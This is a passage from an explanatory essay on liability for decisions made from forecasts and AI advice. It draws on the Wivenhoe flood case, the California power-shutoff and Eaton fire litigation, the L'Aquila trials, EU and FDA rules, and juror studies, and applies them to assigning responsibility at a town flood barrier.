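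The engineers limited releases to keep the two main bridges open. The one-day forecast for 9 January was 40 to 60 mm of rain, but 124 to 210 mm fell on the three catchments above the dam. The lake rose by more than 3 m in a day. On 11 January the engineers had to release water at up to about 7,500 cubic metres a second to protect the dam, and this water joined the swollen tributaries on the way to Brisbane and Ipswich.

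### The finding of negligence and the settlement

Rodriguez & Sons, which owned a flooded sports shop, sued Seqwater, SunWater and the State on behalf of about 6,870 people and businesses. It sued in New South Wales because Queensland had no class action law at the time.

The shop won at trial in *Rodriguez & Sons Pty Ltd v Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority* (2019). The Supreme Court of New South Wales found that the engineers should have used the forecasts to choose their strategy and given the city priority over the bridges. It described their conduct as "systemic failures" to apply a manual they had written themselves, not mistakes made under pressure. The judge relied on simulations by the shop's expert, Dr Christensen, in which earlier water releases kept the shop dry.

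The employers were vicariously liable, meaning they had to pay for their employees' negligence. The judge assigned 50% of the damages to Seqwater, 30% to SunWater and 20% to the State. He based these shares mainly on how many shifts each engineer had worked, which is a fair way to divide the damages but not a good measure of who was most to blame.

SunWater and the State settled for 440 million Australian dollars in 2021, according to Lawyerly. SunWater then tried to claim on its insurance, but the courts found that the insurers could refuse to pay (*High Court rejects SunWater Wivenhoe dispute appeal application*). In April 2023, the High Court rejected SunWater's final application to appeal, according to Fredenburgh (2023) in *High Court snubs Sunwater in appeal over coverage for $440M floods settlement*.

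### Why the appeal cleared Seqwater

Seqwater did not settle, and in September 2021 it won its appeal. However, the Court of Appeal mostly agreed with the trial judge about forecasts. The engineers had to take forecast rain into account, including the four-day forecast, because a one-day forecast alone gave them too little time. Seqwater had argued that they needed to use forecasts only in a general, "qualitative" way. The judges found this distinction unhelpful. They reasoned that a computer can produce an exact figure, but the proper use of that figure depends on how uncertain the inputs are. The test is whether the engineers' steps were reasonable given what they knew and how uncertain it was.

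The appeal depended partly on what a predicted water level means. The trial judge had read the manual as telling engineers to predict the level as if they would release no water. The appeal judges used an example to show why this was wrong. Suppose the lake stands at 68 m, with 500 cubic metres a second flowing in and the same amount flowing out. The level won't change. But if the engineers assume the gates are closed, they must predict that the lake will gain 172,000 megalitres over four days, and switch to a strategy for protecting a city that is in no danger. Dr Christensen's simulations all relied on this assumption, so the appeal judges overturned most of the findings of negligence.

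Seqwater also benefited from a more lenient standard. Section 36 of Queensland's Civil Liability Act protects public bodies unless their conduct was so unreasonable that no such body could properly consider it reasonable. Hearsay, the journal of Queensland's barristers, sets out the four grades of conduct that the court distinguished:

| Conduct, judged by what was known at the time | Ordinary defendant | Public body under section 36 |
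|---|---|---|
| The right course, though it might do harm | Not liable | Not liable |
| An error of judgement that some people would have avoided | Not liable | Not liable |
| Something a reasonable person taking precautions would not have done | Liable | Not liable |
| Something nobody in that position could consider reasonable | Liable | Liable |

The third row made a difference for Mr Malone. He accepted in cross-examination that by 11 am on 9 January the only reasonable decision was to release more water. The appeal judges agreed that his concession was based on what he knew at the time, but they still found no breach. No witness had said what another dam operator would have thought of his conduct. Four experienced engineers had agreed on the plan, and Mr Ayre was in charge. Mr Malone had helped to arrange a meeting to review the strategy, and the judges thought it unrealistic to expect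 him to flood the bridges on his own authority before that meeting.

This protected Mr Malone from becoming a moral crumple zone. But the court could hold Seqwater liable only for its own two employees, because two employers can't both be vicariously liable for the same person. Mr Ayre, who had set the strategy, worked for another employer, which had already settled. Splitting the team among three employers therefore created a responsibility gap even without machine learning.

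Hindsight also made the engineers look worse. Brisbane would have had some flooding even if Wivenhoe had released nothing, but for most of 9 January it was not clear that the city would flood at all. The simulations also included large releases on 11 January. In two of them, the flow near the city peaked at about 8,300 cubic metres a second, compared with an actual peak of 10,700. Under those simulations, an owner whose property would have flooded at the lower flow had no claim, however badly the engineers had behaved.

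The court took a broader view of responsibility on one point. Seqwater argued that no single engineer's shift could account for the damage to a particular building. The judges replied that dividing the engineers' conduct into shifts was artificial because they had worked together.

The shop asked Australia's highest court, the High Court, to hear the case. On 12 April 2022 the court refused, saying that the case was not "a suitable vehicle" for considering section 36, Hearsay reports. The High Court has therefore not ruled on the lenient standard in this case. The settlement with SunWater and the State stood, as the litigation funder IMF confirms, so the victims could recover half of their damages.

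The appeal court said that Mr Malone should have changed strategy before the meeting on the afternoon of 9 January, so the outcome of the appeal does not show that the engineers handled the flood well. The court also said that a competent engineer need not have expected the lake to pass 74 m until that evening, which is hard to reconcile with its criticism of Mr Malone. A private company without the protection of section 36 might have lost because of that criticism. Crown Law's *Application of s 36 of the Civil Liability Act 2003 (Qld)*, a note by the Queensland government's own lawyers, welcomes the greater scope that public bodies now have to defend such claims.

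### Cutting the power before a fire

At Wivenhoe, the victims complained that the engineers had acted too late. In California, electricity companies sometimes switch off power lines when dry, windy weather is forecast, because a damaged line can start a wildfire in those conditions. Californians have sued the companies both for acting on forecasts and for failing to act.

In autumn 2019, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) repeatedly cut off its customers' power. Anthony Gantner sued on their behalf for $2.5 billion, for losses such as spoiled food, lost business and days without running water. He argued that PG&E had made the cuts necessary by neglecting its grid for decades.

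The California Supreme Court ruled against Gantner. Justice Liu (2023), in *Gantner v. PG&E Corp*, explained that state law bars lawsuits that would interfere with the Public Utilities Commission, which regulates power cuts made to prevent fires. The commission allows these cuts only as a last resort, when the reduction in fire risk outweighs the harm to the public. If companies had to pay damages for every justified cut, fear of lawsuits could influence a decision that should depend on safety.

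The commission fined PG&E more than $106 million, mostly for failing to notify customers properly. About 50,000 customers received no advance notice, including some 1,100 in a program for people with medical needs. The commission also found that PG&E had not weighed the dangers of cutting the power. But the commission can't award damages, so customers bore their losses. The court left open whether people could sue over a power cut that broke the commission's rules.

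California can also make a company pay for the property its equipment burns, even without negligence. Suppose a power cut costs customers $10 million and would prevent a fire costing $1 billion. Under the cost-loss rule, the company should cut the power when the chance of a fire exceeds 1%. But a company that pays for fires and not for cuts would save money by cutting the power even when a fire is very unlikely. Lawsuits can't discourage these excessive cuts, so the commission has to do it through rules and fines.

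### The line that was already off

The Eaton fire near Pasadena began on 7 January 2025 and killed 19 people. Los Angeles County and two cities sued Southern California Edison over the fire. The county's *Complaint for Damages* accuses the company of failing to switch off its circuits despite a Red Flag Warning, the official alert for dangerous fire weather. According to LAist, the plaintiffs say that the National Weather Service had warned of the windstorm days in advance.

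Claims Journal's *Edison Must Face Jury Over Equipment's Role in Massive 2025 Fire* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the county's fire department blamed the 2025 fire on electrical arcing at an out-of-service tower. Lawyers for the victims say that a surge on a nearby active line briefly sent current through the idle one. If they are right, switching off the active line might have prevented the fire, but a rule based only on the risk from lines in use could have missed the danger.

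A first trial, due in late January 2027, will be about whether Edison must pay for property damage even if it was not negligent. Edison argues that this rule, called strict liability, doesn't apply to a line that has been idle since 1971. In October 2026 the judge refused to rule for Edison on that point without a trial. A ruling on strict liability could settle who pays but leave open whether Edison should have cut the power.

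Meanwhile, Edison has filed lawsuits claiming that Los Angeles County's agencies sent evacuation warnings too late, according to PBS's *Southern California Edison files lawsuits claiming series of missteps*. Victims' families have also sued Genasys, which supplied the county's alert software, over late warnings to a historically African American neighbourhood. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Genasys denies wrongdoing. A court may have to decide whether any delay came from the software or from the officials who used it, which will be difficult without a record of who did what and when.

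### Reassurance in L'Aquila

In the L'Aquila case, Italian prosecutors charged scientists and an official over how they had assessed and communicated earthquake risk, not for failing to predict an earthquake. By early 2009, small tremors had shaken the city for months, and a technician was alarming residents with predictions based on radon gas. Six scientists met officials on 31 March to assess the risk. Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of the civil protection agency, told a television interviewer that the tremors were a good sign because they released energy, a claim with no scientific basis. On 6 April an earthquake killed more than 300 people.

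Prosecutors argued that some victims would normally have gone outdoors after a tremor but stayed inside because officials had reassured them. In 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and the six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years. An appeal court acquitted the scientists in 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions in 2015.

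Nobody could have forecast the date of the earthquake, but officials could still have described the risk honestly. Suppose the tremors had raised the chance of a major earthquake that week from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000. An official could truthfully have said that a major earthquake was unlikely but 100 times more likely than usual. Families could then have decided for themselves whether to sleep outside. They lost that choice when they were told that the danger had fallen.

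A weather assistant that describes conditions as calm when it can't see official alerts gives people a reason to stay where they are. The deployer should check the assistant's reassuring messages as strictly as its alarms, especially since reassurance doesn't lead to a closure or an evacuation that someone has to approve.

### What the rules require now

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Someone injured by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or its link to the harm when technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove. The court must consider a product's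 ability to keep learning after sale when deciding whether it is defective. This answers part of Matthias's worry, at least about who pays for the harm.

Under the directive, a flood after a calibrated 9% forecast is not evidence of a defect. The directive compensates only people, and not for property they use exclusively for work. If a software fault flooded the low road, householders could claim for their homes, but a company like Rodriguez & Sons could not claim for its stock. Information alone is not a product, although a data feed that a product needs to work can count as part of that product.

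Anyone, including a deployer, who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into service is legally treated as a manufacturer and takes on the manufacturer's liability. A hospital that retrains a sepsis model on its own records should check whether this applies to it.

The EU's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can understand the output, override it and stop the system. Developers must also help those people guard against automation bias. Deployers must choose reviewers with the competence, training and authority for the job, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that EU lawmakers have postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists,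 and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

The list of uses includes safety components in the supply of water and electricity, but it doesn't mention flood defences, so the barrier might not qualify. The Act gives people affected by some high-risk decisions a right to an explanation, but this right doesn't cover infrastructure systems. A resident who wants to know why the gates stayed open may have to rely on other laws or on the council's willingness to explain.

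In the United States, some decision-support software is not regulated as a medical device. One condition is that doctors can independently review the basis for its advice, so they don't have to rely primarily on it. In January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reissued its guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, and relaxed its approach to software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. Alerts for time-critical decisions are generally still regulated, because a doctor in an emergency may not have time to review the basis for them.

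The FDA's reasoning is sensible, but the exemption creates a risk for doctors because it depends on their being able to check the software's advice. If the hospital gives them 20 seconds per patient, they are responsible for a check they can't do, and the developer and the regulator may not notice.

### How jurors judge a doctor who overrules AI

American juries often decide whether a doctor was negligent. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, gave members of the public written cases in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The cases differed in what an AI system had found. The table shows the share of participants who sided with the patient:

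| What the AI found | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| There was no AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI missed it too | 50% | 64% |
| The AI found it, and the radiologist disagreed | 73% | 79% |

Participants blamed the radiologist more for disagreeing with a correct AI, and agreeing with a wrong one did not clearly protect the radiologist from blame. Telling them the AI's error rates reduced the blame, most clearly in the brain-bleed case. A hospital that wants to protect doctors who use their judgement should therefore keep good figures on false alarms.

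*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), an earlier experiment with about 2,000 American adults, also varied the AI's advice. Participants judged doctors more reasonable if they accepted a recommendation of standard care, but rejecting an unusual recommendation in favour of standard care did not similarly improve their judgment of the doctor.

Participants in such studies read short summaries, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with each other, so the percentages may not apply in a courtroom. The larger problem is that correct decisions to ignore a false alarm never reach a jury, because nobody sues a radiologist over them. If the barrier's officer faces blame only for rejecting true alerts, the officer is safest accepting every alert. The season then costs 480,000, whereas an officer using good judgement could have reduced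 that to 430,000.

### Assigning responsibility before the flood

A deployer can settle much of this in advance by naming one person for each decision. "The flood team" is not enough, as Wivenhoe showed. At the barrier, the assignment could look like this:

| Decision | Who decides and explains | Who pays first if it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The 10% threshold | The council | The town's flood fund |
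| The forecasting software and its updates | The developer | The developer, up to a limit in the contract |
| Accepting or rejecting an alert | The duty officer on that shift | The town, as the officer's employer |
| Stopping a gate in an emergency | Anyone on the crew | The town |

The council should then write down the rule for acting, the reasons for it and the costs the council assumed. The rule must include any assumptions behind the predicted level, such as whether "above 4.0 m" means the level with the gates open. A similar ambiguity helped decide a case worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Before adopting the rule, the council could have three officers apply it to the same ten past forecasts, and revise the wording if their decisions differ.

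The town's monitoring log, which records each forecast, recommendation, action and reason, will also serve as evidence. It should include days when the crew did nothing, because a decision to leave the gates open at 9% is the most likely to need explaining. At Wivenhoe, the judges used the engineers' situation reports and event log to reconstruct decisions almost hour by hour, ten years later. They found no sign in those documents that the engineers were doing anything other than trying to reduce flooding, and no one could have shown this as convincingly from memory.

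The duty officer also needs enough time to check an alert and the authority to act on the result. Mr Malone accepted in court that what he knew on 9 January had called for larger releases, but he was following a strategy that Mr Ayre had set. The town could let the duty officer close the gates alone, even if a superior disagrees, but require a second person's agreement to leave them open after an alert. A needless closure costs 10,000, so the town can afford to let one person make that decision.

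The contract with the developer should follow the same division. The developer could accept liability for software that ignores a stuck gauge or an update that breaks the calculation, and the town could accept liability for its threshold and staffing. The contract should also guarantee access to the logs after an accident. Each side should ask its insurer in writing whether the policy covers these duties, because SunWater's insurer did not pay when needed.

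Residents have not signed the contract, so it can't take away their right to sue, and the EU directive forbids manufacturers to exclude their liability to injured people by contract. The developer may also be unable to pay what it promised. If it supplies 50 barriers and one faulty update leaves them all open during a flood, it owes 5 million at once. That could bankrupt a small company, and the towns would have to pay instead.

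Even reasonable decisions sometimes lead to losses, and no procedure can prevent this. The town could pay for these losses from a fund without determining who was at fault. With two missed floods in a typical season, the fund would need about 200,000 a year, plus a reserve for bad years. Whether taxpayers, shipowners or the residents of the low road should contribute is a political question.

A written rule may also make the council look worse in court, because it will show that the council chose its threshold knowing it would miss some floods. Every threshold involves that choice, but a council with no written rule could more easily deny making it.
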